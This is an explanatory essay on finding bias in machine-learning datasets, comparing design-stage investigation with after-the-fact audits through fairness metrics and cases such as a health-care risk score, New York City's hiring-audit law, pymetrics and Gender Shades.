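# Investigating bias while a dataset is designed, compared with auditing it afterwards

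## The two points at which bias can be looked for

Developers build a machine learning system by gathering examples (photographs, loan records, web pages), usually labelling them, and running a program that adjusts a model until it reproduces the patterns in those examples. If the examples cover some people poorly, or the labels reflect somebody's prejudice, the model tends to have the same fault. In this field, "bias" mostly means a difference of this kind between groups of people that someone has reason to object to. In the best-known case, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the programs were almost never wrong about lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33% for darker-skinned women.

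People can look for such faults at two points. In an *after-the-fact audit*, they check a finished dataset, or a model trained with it, for bias; the face-analysis test was one such audit. In a *design-stage investigation*, they work on possible bias while they can still change the dataset's purpose, labels, groups, sources and filters. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes an auditor as starting from a model that behaves badly and working back through the choices that might explain it. A team that builds from scratch instead writes down what fair behaviour would be, then goes through the choices at each step and avoids those that work against it.

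### The stages of a dataset's life

Researchers divide the life of a dataset in different ways. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind and sorted their difficulties into five phases: requirements, design, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. A finer division makes it easier to see where each kind of check applies.

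| Stage | What people do | Which check can act |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide what the dataset is for and whom it concerns | Design-stage investigation |
| Label | Choose the quantity that the model will predict | Design-stage investigation |
| Sources | Choose the places, records or websites to draw on | Design-stage investigation |
| Collection | Gather the items | Design-stage investigation, as items come in |
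| Annotation | Attach labels and descriptions to the items | Design-stage investigation, as labels come in |
| Filtering | Drop items that look faulty, duplicate or unsuitable | Design-stage investigation |
| Release | Fix a version and hand it to users | After-the-fact audit of the dataset |
| Training | Fit a model to the data | After-the-fact audit of the model |
| Use | Act on what the model puts out | After-the-fact audit, repeated over time |

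Bias can enter in any of these rows. One curator interviewed by Zhao and colleagues had a problem with sources, finding plenty of web images from India, Japan and the United States but very few from African and Middle Eastern countries. Another had seen quality filters remove African-American vernacular because it was not standard English. In the interviews for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), a practitioner described treating customers with incomes above ten million dollars as outliers because the data included too few of them to model. Those customers are not disadvantaged, but data cleaning can remove disadvantaged groups in the same way when they are small enough to look like noise.

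The remedy for bias depends on where the fault arose. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary engineers. The first builds a smile detector that misses more smiles on women than on men, and it improves when she adds more photographs of women. The second builds a model to predict which job candidates are suitable, using ratings that human assessors gave to earlier candidates, and it marks women down. He also adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes. The first engineer's problem was in the sampling, but the second's was in the *target label*, the quantity a model is trained to predict. He wanted to know who was qualified but had only a record of whom the assessors liked, so more data with the same kind of label repeated the error.

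Most written advice concerns the later stages. Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, collected 65 blog posts, reports and technical articles and sorted the passages on how teams should handle fairness. They counted 55 passages on training and correcting models, 31 on monitoring and evaluation, 30 on data practices and 14 on requirements and policy. These counts measure what people write about, so they are only indirect evidence of what teams do. Black and colleagues surveyed academic work on fairness and found that it also concentrated on the modelling stage. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, write that practitioners still measure bias after training and then try to correct it.

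### Training corpora and benchmarks

Datasets do two different jobs, and a fault does different harm in each.

A *training corpus* is the data from which a model learns, and gaps in the data carry over to the model. Suresh and Guttag discuss the example of ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images. About 45% of its images come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on it did worse at recognising several categories, including "bridegroom", in photographs from countries such as Pakistan and India than in photographs from North America and Western Europe.

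A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items on which researchers score and compare models. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition that includes a dataset, a metric, and a community that uses the two as a shared way to compare methods. Models are not supposed to learn from a benchmark, but its scores influence people. Developers use them to decide which versions of a model to keep, and buyers and regulators read them too. A lopsided benchmark therefore misleads everyone who relies on it, including developers whose training data had no particular fault.

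Suresh and Guttag report that darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% of those in IJB-A, two common face benchmarks. Suppose a program gets a third of the darker-skinned women wrong and makes no other mistakes. It would still score about 97.5% on Adience and 98.5% on IJB-A, and so look excellent on both. After the Buolamwini and Gebru test, some developers began to score their programs on more balanced sets of faces, where such a gap lowers the overall score more.

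Developers commonly split one dataset into a part for training and a part for testing. Any group missing from the training part is then probably missing from the testing part as well.

### Measures of difference between groups

A *sensitive attribute* is a property by which people compare groups, such as sex, age, race or disability. Many of the usual lists come from law. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) summarises for civil servants the UK's Equality Act of 2010, which covers age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. The European Convention on Human Rights adds others, including language, political opinion and property.

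Developers can't avoid bias just by deleting the sensitive attribute from the data. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a model can often infer the attribute from other features. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) gives the example of a postcode, which can predict race. Deleting the attribute also leaves developers unable to compare groups.

The simplest comparison uses the *subgroup error rate*, the share of a group's items that the model gets wrong. It often helps to separate *false positives*, where the model wrongly predicts yes, from *false negatives*, where it wrongly predicts no. Which matters more depends on the prediction's consequences. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) contrasts housing inspections that end in fines, where a false positive hurts someone, with housing assistance, where a false negative hurts the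 person the model overlooked.

Two further measures come up constantly. Write $A$ for group membership, $\hat{Y}$ for the model's decision (1 for yes, 0 for no) and $Y$ for the true outcome. *Demographic parity* holds when the model says yes equally often in both groups:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

*Equal opportunity*, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, makes the same demand only among people whose true outcome is the favourable one:

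$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0,\, Y=1) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1,\, Y=1)$$

For a loan, that means people who would repay have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to. A stricter version, *equalized odds*, also requires approval rates among people who would default to be equal across groups.

The two measures can disagree. In an invented example, a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 80 in the first group and 50 in the second would repay. A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those who would repay. Equal opportunity holds, because every good borrower in either group gets a loan, but demographic parity fails, because the approval rates are 80% and 50%. Suppose the lender restores parity by approving 80 people from the second group at random. On average, 40 of them would repay, 40 would default, and 10 good borrowers in that group would go without loans.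 Parity now holds, but equal opportunity fails, because 100% of good borrowers in the first group get loans and only 80% in the second do. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it can rule out a perfectly accurate predictor and because it permits careful selection in one group alongside careless selection in the other. Their own measure, equal opportunity, depends on $Y$ recording the outcome people care about, which it did not do in the hiring example above.

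### A small audit with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor has a trained model and 1,000 test items, each labeled with the correct answer and the person's group. The figures are invented.

| Group | Test items | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| B | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| Both | 1,000 | 57 | 5.7% |

The bottom row shows only that the model is right more than 94% of the time. The overall error rate is an average weighted by group size, 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 12%, so it is close to group A's rate even though group B's is much higher. An auditor who splits the total by group finds that the model fails members of group B 2.4 times as often as members of group A.

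The weighting also affects what developers choose to work on. Halving the error rate in group B, from 12% to 6%, lowers the overall rate by 0.6 points, while reducing group A's rate from 5% to 4% lowers it by 0.9 points. A team that chooses projects by their effect on the overall rate would pick the second.

With only 100 items from group B, a standard 95% confidence interval around the 12% runs from about 7% to 20%, so the auditor can be fairly sure that a gap exists but much less sure of its size.

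Saleiro and colleagues released Aequitas, an open-source toolkit for this kind of audit, in May 2018, and IBM's AI Fairness 360 followed later that year. A user of Aequitas uploads the model's decisions, the true outcomes and the attributes, and names one group as the reference. The toolkit divides each group's rate by the reference group's rate and checks whether the ratio lies between a threshold $\tau$ and $1/\tau$. With $\tau = 0.8$, a figure that echoes a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, the acceptable range is 0.8 to 1.25. The invented model's ratio of 2.4 is far outside this range. Saleiro and colleagues intended data scientists to run these checks before choosing a model, and policymakers to run them before accepting one and periodically afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues observe that Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and a third toolkit, Fairlearn, all focus on model development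 and give little help with setting requirements.

### Measuring the make-up of a dataset

Calculating error rates requires a model, but *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) precisely defines two other measures that can be calculated from the data alone.

*Representation bias* is the gap between a group's share of the data and a target share that someone has chosen. If $s_k$ equals 1 when an item shows a member of group $k$ and 0 otherwise, its average over the dataset, $\mathbb{E}[s_k]$, is the group's actual share. With $\pi_k$ as the target,

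$$\text{representation bias} = \max_k \left|\, \pi_k - \mathbb{E}[s_k] \,\right|$$

The maximum comes from the group furthest from its target. If men appear in 80% of the images and women in 20%, against a target of half each, the representation bias is 0.3. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) uses nearly the same quantity but keeps the sign, which shows whether a group appears too often or too rarely. Suresh and Guttag use "representation bias" more loosely, for any case where a model is trained on too few examples of some group to do well on it.

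The formula does not specify the target, and no calculation can determine which target is right. The measured bias depends heavily on this choice. Suresh and Guttag note that women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018. If 5% of a collection of chief-executive photographs show women, its representation bias is zero when the target is the actual share in 2018, and 0.45 when the target is an even split.

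*Association bias* is the difference between groups in how often a label goes with them. With $y_r$ equal to 1 when an item carries label $r$,

$$\text{association bias} = \max_{k,\,r} \left|\, \mathbb{E}[y_r \mid s_k = 1] - \mathbb{E}[y_r \mid s_k = 0] \,\right|$$

This is demographic parity applied to labels instead of decisions. A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 images of men, 80 of them labelled "pilot", and 1,000 images of women, 20 of them with that label. The rates are 8% and 2%, so the association bias is 0.06 if no other label has a wider gap. The dataset has equal numbers of men and women, so its representation bias is zero if the target is an even split. Conversely, a dataset that is 80% men, with 5% of each sex labelled "pilot", has no association bias for that label but a large representation bias. *Biased Heritage* (2025), which covers datasets of facial expressions, makes a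 similar distinction between a group that is scarce across all emotions and a group whose share varies from one emotion to another.

Both measures also apply to a trained model. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues replace the group's share with the average probability that the model assigns to that group, and the label with the model's prediction. Researchers can therefore compute each measure on an unfinished dataset, on the released dataset, and on a model later trained on it.

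Investigating bias during dataset design and auditing for it afterwards differ in degree. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes dataset development as a cycle with feedback loops, and Saleiro and colleagues include the need to "collect more and better data" among the decisions an audit should inform. An audit of one version can therefore serve as design work for the next, provided that someone builds it.

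## What an audit of a finished dataset finds and what it misses

The case against relying on late audits consists of four claims. An auditor who doesn't question the choice of target label will miss a bad one. No audit can compare groups that are absent from the data, or use attributes that nobody recorded. Test items drawn from the same source as the training items share that source's faults. And repair is difficult once other people depend on the data. Each claim is true in some cases and false in others, and much of the best evidence for these claims comes from audits.

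### A health-care score that predicted cost

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so the systems buy software that scores patients by risk. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, found that one widely used score favoured white patients over Black patients who were just as ill.

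The study followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward for its programme anyone who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The score was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Insurance records have no column for need, so the developer chose total medical cost as the target label. The model predicted each patient's cost from the previous year's claims and did not use race.

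A common test of a risk score is *calibration*: people with the same score should have the same outcome on average, whichever group they belong to. Write $R$ for the score, $C$ for cost and $H$ for the number of active chronic conditions. The score roughly passed the test against cost and failed it against health:

$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx \mathbb{E}[C \mid R, \text{white}], \qquad \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{white}]$$

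| Patients compared | Outcome | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the median score | Yearly cost | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| In the top 5% of scores | Yearly cost | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| At the 97th percentile | Active chronic conditions | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The two results differ because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care such as transport and work, and to distrust and discrimination in the relationship between patients and doctors. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

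The study's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, instead describe the increase as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But the simulation used each patient's recorded illnesses to make the swaps, so 46.5% describes a score with no racial gap in health, which is more than a new label could be expected to achieve.

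To measure the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in their target, then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
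| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. But it also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money.

The study that found this bias was itself an after-the-fact audit, and it succeeded because the researchers checked the score against something other than its own label. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries had assessed ten widely used risk scores, including this one, only by how accurately they predicted cost, the label itself. The diagnosis codes needed to count illnesses were among the model's inputs, so even an auditor confined to the developer's data could have found the gap by questioning the label. The developer could also have found it while choosing the label. Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers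 had known for at least two decades that less money goes to Black patients with the same needs.

Ragnedda and Ruiu conclude that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it begins after an institution has chosen its objective. They want auditors to report who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, and why each proxy stands for the underlying goal. The audit would then cover the label too, but only if somebody had kept a record of the choice.

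### What New York City's required audit computes

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, enforced since July 2023, makes one kind of audit compulsory. Employers may use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. The auditor takes the share of each category of applicants whom the tool selects, and divides it by the share in the most selected category:

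$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the category}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected category}}$$

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84.

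This is demographic parity written as a ratio. Calculating it doesn't require a record of who would have done the job well, which is an advantage when such records are prejudiced. For example, a tool trained on the ratings of assessors who disliked women would probably show a low ratio for women. But the ratio also leaves out real differences in need or merit, which can badly mislead an auditor, as the health-care score shows. Black patients made up 11.9% of the hospital's sample and 17.7% of those automatically selected, so the score selected them more often than white patients. New York's formula would have given white patients an impact ratio of about 0.63, and an auditor who relied on it would have concluded that the score was unfair to white patients.

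A bad audit result has limited consequences. According to the guidance in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law requires no specific action after an audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller examined the department's work in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of compliance.

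### A vendor that passes overall and fails by position

The city lets a vendor pool data from several employers for one audit, even if those employers used the tool for different types of job. The Stanford-led study *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that this pooling can hide large differences.

The records came from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. Applicants who score 0.5 or more are recommended, and employers are unlikely to look further at anyone else. The data covered about 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to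 December 2022.

Bommasani and colleagues used the American standard for *adverse impact*, which applies when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the tools recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants is 0.90 times the rate for white applicants, which is above the four-fifths threshold, so the vendor passes.

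They then tested each position separately, since American guidelines judge discrimination job by job.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Share of those showing adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications going to them | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

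These figures include a correction for the false alarms that come from running hundreds of tests. Without it, 17.6% of the positions show adverse impact on Black applicants.

In an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), study co-author Sarah Bana described a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. Averaging can also hide a problem without such a reversal, because results from positions where a group does well dilute those from positions where it does badly. White applicants faced adverse impact at only 0.5% of positions, which suggests that much of the masking here came from dilution.

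The researchers also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions received no recommendation at all, more than chance would produce if the decisions were independent. For comparison, they reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, and found that the share of applicants rejected everywhere was what independent decisions would produce. An audit of one employer's tool cannot show that the same people are being rejected everywhere, because it does not follow applicants from one employer to another.

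The study covers only one vendor, which uses an unusual method, and it has no data on how well the applicants would have done the jobs. Adverse impact can justify an investigation under American law, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. Still, the main finding supports better audits at least as much as it counts against auditing. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position, which an auditor with the vendor's records could do now.

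The case also shows a limit of design-stage work. pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model before a client uses it, and outside researchers it funded had confirmed that it did so when training the seven models they inspected. Adverse impact still appeared once real people applied. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the company developed its models, so they cannot say why.

### Absent groups and unrecorded attributes

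An auditor can split results only by recorded attributes. About 60% of the pymetrics applicants had no recorded race, which is a large part of why fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect that their figures understate the problem, because they left out applicants with no recorded race and positions with too few applicants whose race was recorded.

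New York's rule has the same difficulty. Auditors may not use software to infer a missing race or sex, and they report only how many people fall into the unknown category. They may also exclude any category with less than 2% of the data from the impact ratios if they explain why and publish its size and selection rate. In the city's worked example, Native American women are the only category with a ratio below four-fifths, at 0.789, but an auditor could omit that ratio because they make up 0.7% of the applicants. The tool selects seven of the 17 women in this category, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. That is a statistical reason to allow the omission, but an audit can't show that a tool treats a group fairly without measuring that group.

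New York's audit includes no calculations for age or disability. Dunham describes a lawsuit that Derek Mobley filed in 2023 against Workday, a large provider of personnel software, alleging discrimination by both, as well as by race.

Auditors can collect information that the dataset lacks. Labour economists have long sent employers pairs of applications that differ only in a name or another sign of group membership, which they can do without any records from the employer. Researchers can also relabel old data, as some later did for the people in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images. But new labels cannot add a group that is missing from the training data.

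### Gender Shades and the use of an outside test set

When developers split one dataset into training and test items, a model can pass its test for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Biderman and colleagues cite language models trained on standard datasets to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models did well on test items of the same kind, but some relied on superficial sentence structure. This was a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label for reasons unrelated to the task, and the models failed when researchers wrote test items in which it gave the wrong answer.

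*Gender Shades*, a 2018 face-analysis audit by Buolamwini and Gebru, avoided this problem by using a new test set. Common face benchmarks contained few darker-skinned women, so the researchers assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each for skin type. They ran commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on the photographs. The programs had overall error rates between about 6% and 12%, but much higher rates for darker-skinned women.

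Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The auditors also tested programs from two companies that the original audit had not named. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the program from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5%. The contrast with the named companies suggests that being named in public led them to act. It isn't conclusive, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs before, so we don't know how much their programs had improved. The follow-up also used the same faces as the original audit, so it can't show how much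 the named companies' programs improved on other faces. Even so, this is the clearest example of an audit leading to repair, and the auditors had no access to the training data.

### Repair after release

The companies that made the face programs could fix them because each controlled its own model and could release a new version. A dataset that thousands of people have already downloaded is harder to fix.

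ImageNet, first released in 2009, took its category names from WordNet, a database of English words, and so acquired slurs and insults as labels for photographs of people. About a decade later, its creators reviewed the 2,832 categories of people. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020), by Kaiyu Yang and colleagues, reports that they marked 1,593 as offensive or sensitive and removed them, along with about 600,000 images. They judged that only 158 of the remaining 1,239 named something a photograph could clearly show, as it can with "cyclist" but not "philanthropist". The creators could have left out most of the categories at the start by asking whether a photograph could clearly show each one.

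The removal could not affect copies already downloaded or models already trained on them. However, the damage was smaller than it appears from the numbers, because most researchers train on a part of ImageNet with 1,000 categories, only three of which are of people.

Fixing bias late can also leave its cause in place. Biderman and colleagues give two examples. Google Photos labelled Black users as apes, and after years of failing to fix this, Google stopped the product from recognising primates at all. When DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which changed the pictures but not the model.

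The health-care score is a counterexample. Its manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to replace the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the data, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Late repair was easy because the company could build the better label from records it already had. If nobody had recorded the illnesses, the company would have had to start collecting that data.

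None of these accounts compares the money or time needed for early and late repair. The claim that late repair takes more is plausible for widely copied datasets and for data that nobody collected, but these cases don't support it as a general rule.

### What audits can find that designers cannot

Three arguments favour audits, and better design would not remove the need for any of them.

The most obvious advantage of a later audit is independence. Researchers from pymetrics published an analysis of its selection rates, pooled across positions, and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny. Outside researchers later split data from pymetrics by position and found adverse impact at dozens of positions. Their agreement with the company gave it no power to edit or veto the research. Obermeyer and colleagues likewise had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished, and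 took no money from it. A design team checking its own work has reasons to stop looking once a result is acceptable, and it may still hold the assumption that caused the fault.

An auditor's independence is useful only if the auditor has access to the data. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they want legislators to consider requiring vendors to share it.

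Audits also catch faults that nobody foresaw. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a review of research on hiring software, cites a 2018 news report that an internal recruiting tool at Amazon had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". A designer could have guessed that a history of hiring men would affect the model, but would have had trouble listing in advance every word that might trigger the bias. Racial bias in the pymetrics games would be even harder to predict, since nothing in them openly refers to race.

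Inspecting a dataset cannot reveal faults that arise in training. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which image classifiers exaggerated the bias in their training data, mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the category the model was supposed to learn. They also note that training language models on human ratings of answers can reduce bias or introduce new bias from the raters. A dataset that meets every target for composition can therefore still produce a biased model, and detecting that bias requires testing the model.

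### Two diagnoses from 2026

Two position papers from the same machine learning conference in 2026 disagree about what holds fairness research back.

Biderman and colleagues think that the field should study how training produces models instead of studying finished ones. They write that researchers have documented bias at length but cannot predict what a given change to the data will do. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in each profession at the rate recorded in official American employment statistics. Matching the share of women in the training images to that rate does not work, and no current training method reliably gives the desired result. By contrast, developers can already forecast a model's average prediction error from its size and computing budget before they train it.

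This criticism of late audits also weakens the case for relying on design. If nobody can predict a model's bias from its data, a design team cannot know which composition will be good enough. It can still avoid known errors, such as a label that stands for the wrong thing. Beyond that, it has to train a model, measure its bias and adjust the data. Biderman and colleagues would like developers to do some of the measuring during training, so that they can rebalance the data when they see a bias forming.

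Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) argue in *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* that unfairness persists mainly because researchers measure it in ways that can't be compared across papers or used to decide whether to release a model. This claim is narrower than the title, which suggests that bad evaluation causes unfairness. They accept that several factors drive it, including biased data. They are writing about models that generate text and images, where the result depends on what the tester asks for.

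To demonstrate this, they used one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to generate 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They used four kinds of prompt and counted how often the texts contained words from a list of stereotypes. The table gives the highest rate among the four religion-and-gender groups.

| Kind of prompt | Highest rate of stereotype words in any group |
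|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continue a story | 23% |
| List the points of a workplace incident | 13% |
| Write a personnel memo | 4% |

An auditor who flagged any group with a rate of stereotyped language above 5% would have flagged all four groups with the story prompts and none with the memo prompts. Across repeated runs of the same prompts with different random seeds, the highest rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%. The experiment is small, and the 5% threshold measures the level of stereotyped language rather than a gap between groups. The four groups looked nearly the same across all the prompts combined. Still, the experiment shows that a tester's choice of prompt can decide whether a model passes.

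Vladimirova and colleagues propose a "Fairness Card", a short document disclosing the prompts, random seeds, groups and scoring methods used to test any model released or compared on fairness. It would also record how the testers counted refusals, because a model that refuses one group's requests more often can look fair if the testers discard those refusals. They concede that a developer could still choose prompts that make its model look fair and disclose them. They also say the standard would be less urgent if large studies showed that verdicts stayed stable across prompts and scoring methods, and that refusals did not fall unequally on different groups.

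Vladimirova and colleagues also respond to the view that data is the bottleneck. They argue that better curation is of little use if nobody can tell whether it reduced the harm, moved it to another group or turned it into refusals. That is a good reason to fix the measurements, but it doesn't show that measurement matters more than data. The health-care score was evaluated precisely and repeatably against cost, and a Fairness Card describing it in full would have left the label unchanged unless a reader objected to it. The two papers are compatible on this point because a theory that predicts bias from data needs a stable measure of bias, and Vladimirova and colleagues give reason to doubt that generative models have one yet.

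## Planning the dataset: purpose, label, groups and sample sizes

The developer of the health-care score could have compared cost with illness before training a model. A team that is still planning its dataset can check each of its choices in a similar way and change them cheaply, because it has not yet paid for any data. The purpose shapes the label and the groups, and the groups determine how many items the team needs.

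### A written purpose

In *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) at Sony AI advise people who build image datasets for testing whether vision systems treat people fairly. They recommend that a team write a *purpose statement* before collecting any data. The statement sets out why the team wants the data, what the dataset should contain, what it may be used for and who the team expects to use it.

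Datasheets and similar documents record much of the same information as a plan written before collection, but Andrews and colleagues object that teams fill them in afterwards and can adjust their account to match the data they gathered. A team that planned to photograph people in 50 countries and reached 20 may sincerely remember a more modest plan. If the team wrote the plan down before collecting the data, anyone can compare it with the result.

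The statement also guards against *purpose creep*, the gradual use of data for purposes that the people in it never agreed to. In one study of ethnicity recognition, researchers had consent from their participants and trained a model to tell Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces apart. Critics objected that China could use such a model in its surveillance of Uyghurs, and it was unclear how much the participants had understood. A list of permitted uses would have given them something definite to accept or refuse. Anyone who downloads the files could still ignore the list, so a team also needs a licence or access controls.

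Reusing a dataset can also make the measurements unreliable. COCO, a popular collection of everyday scenes, records nothing about the people in its pictures, so researchers who want to test fairness with it have to pay annotators to guess their characteristics. Of 28 computer-vision datasets used in fairness research between 2014 and 2021, only eight had fairness as an original aim, and five of those dealt with facial analysis. Andrews and colleagues advise against repurposing datasets at all. This seems too strict for auditors, who have found real faults by relabelling old collections, but it is sound advice for a team with the money to gather its own data.

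### What the label stands in for

The purpose statement names the outcome people care about, but the target label is usually something easier to record. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) distinguishes two ways a label can go wrong. It may measure something other than the outcome of interest, as medical cost did, or it may record a prejudiced human judgement, as the job assessors' ratings did.

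A team can look for both problems by writing down the step that creates each record and asking whether that step works equally well for every group.

| Outcome of interest | What the records hold | Step that creates the record | How groups can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for care | Medical cost | A patient reaches a doctor, who orders treatment | Access to care, trust in doctors |
| Having a disease | A diagnosis | A doctor recognises the disease | Doctors may miss it more often in some groups |
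| Committing a crime | An arrest | Police notice the crime and arrest someone | Police may watch some neighbourhoods more closely |
| Ability to repay a loan | Repayment by past borrowers | A lender approves the loan | People whom lenders rejected leave no record |

Suppose 20% of the people in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors diagnose 90% of the cases in group A but only 60% in group B. The records then show the disease in 18% of group A and 12% of group B. A model that reproduced the records perfectly would predict a disease rate a third lower in group B than in group A, and would miss 40% of the cases in group B. It would still score 100% on any test that used the recorded diagnoses as labels.

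Before settling on the label, the team could examine a few hundred people from each group directly and check what share of the true cases appear in the records. If the shares are similar, the label undercounts the disease but does not favour either group.

### Which attributes to record, and who supplies them

To compare groups, a team has to know who belongs to each one. It can ask people, which gives *self-reported* attributes, or have an annotator or a program guess from appearance or text, which gives *perceived* attributes.

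Andrews and colleagues recommend asking the people in images for their demographic information instead of having annotators guess it. Annotators guess less accurately about people outside their own demographic group, and often they can't guess at all. In one large image collection, annotators could not assign an age group to 40.2% of the people. Dataset builders also tend to discard images on which annotators disagree, which can remove people of mixed ancestry and anyone else who does not fit a stereotype.

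| Attribute | What to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Exact age in years when the picture was taken | Users can form any age bands later |
| Gender | Pronouns, with the option not to answer | Avoids guessing gender from looks |
| Ancestry | One or more regions from a United Nations list | Racial categories vary between countries and over time |
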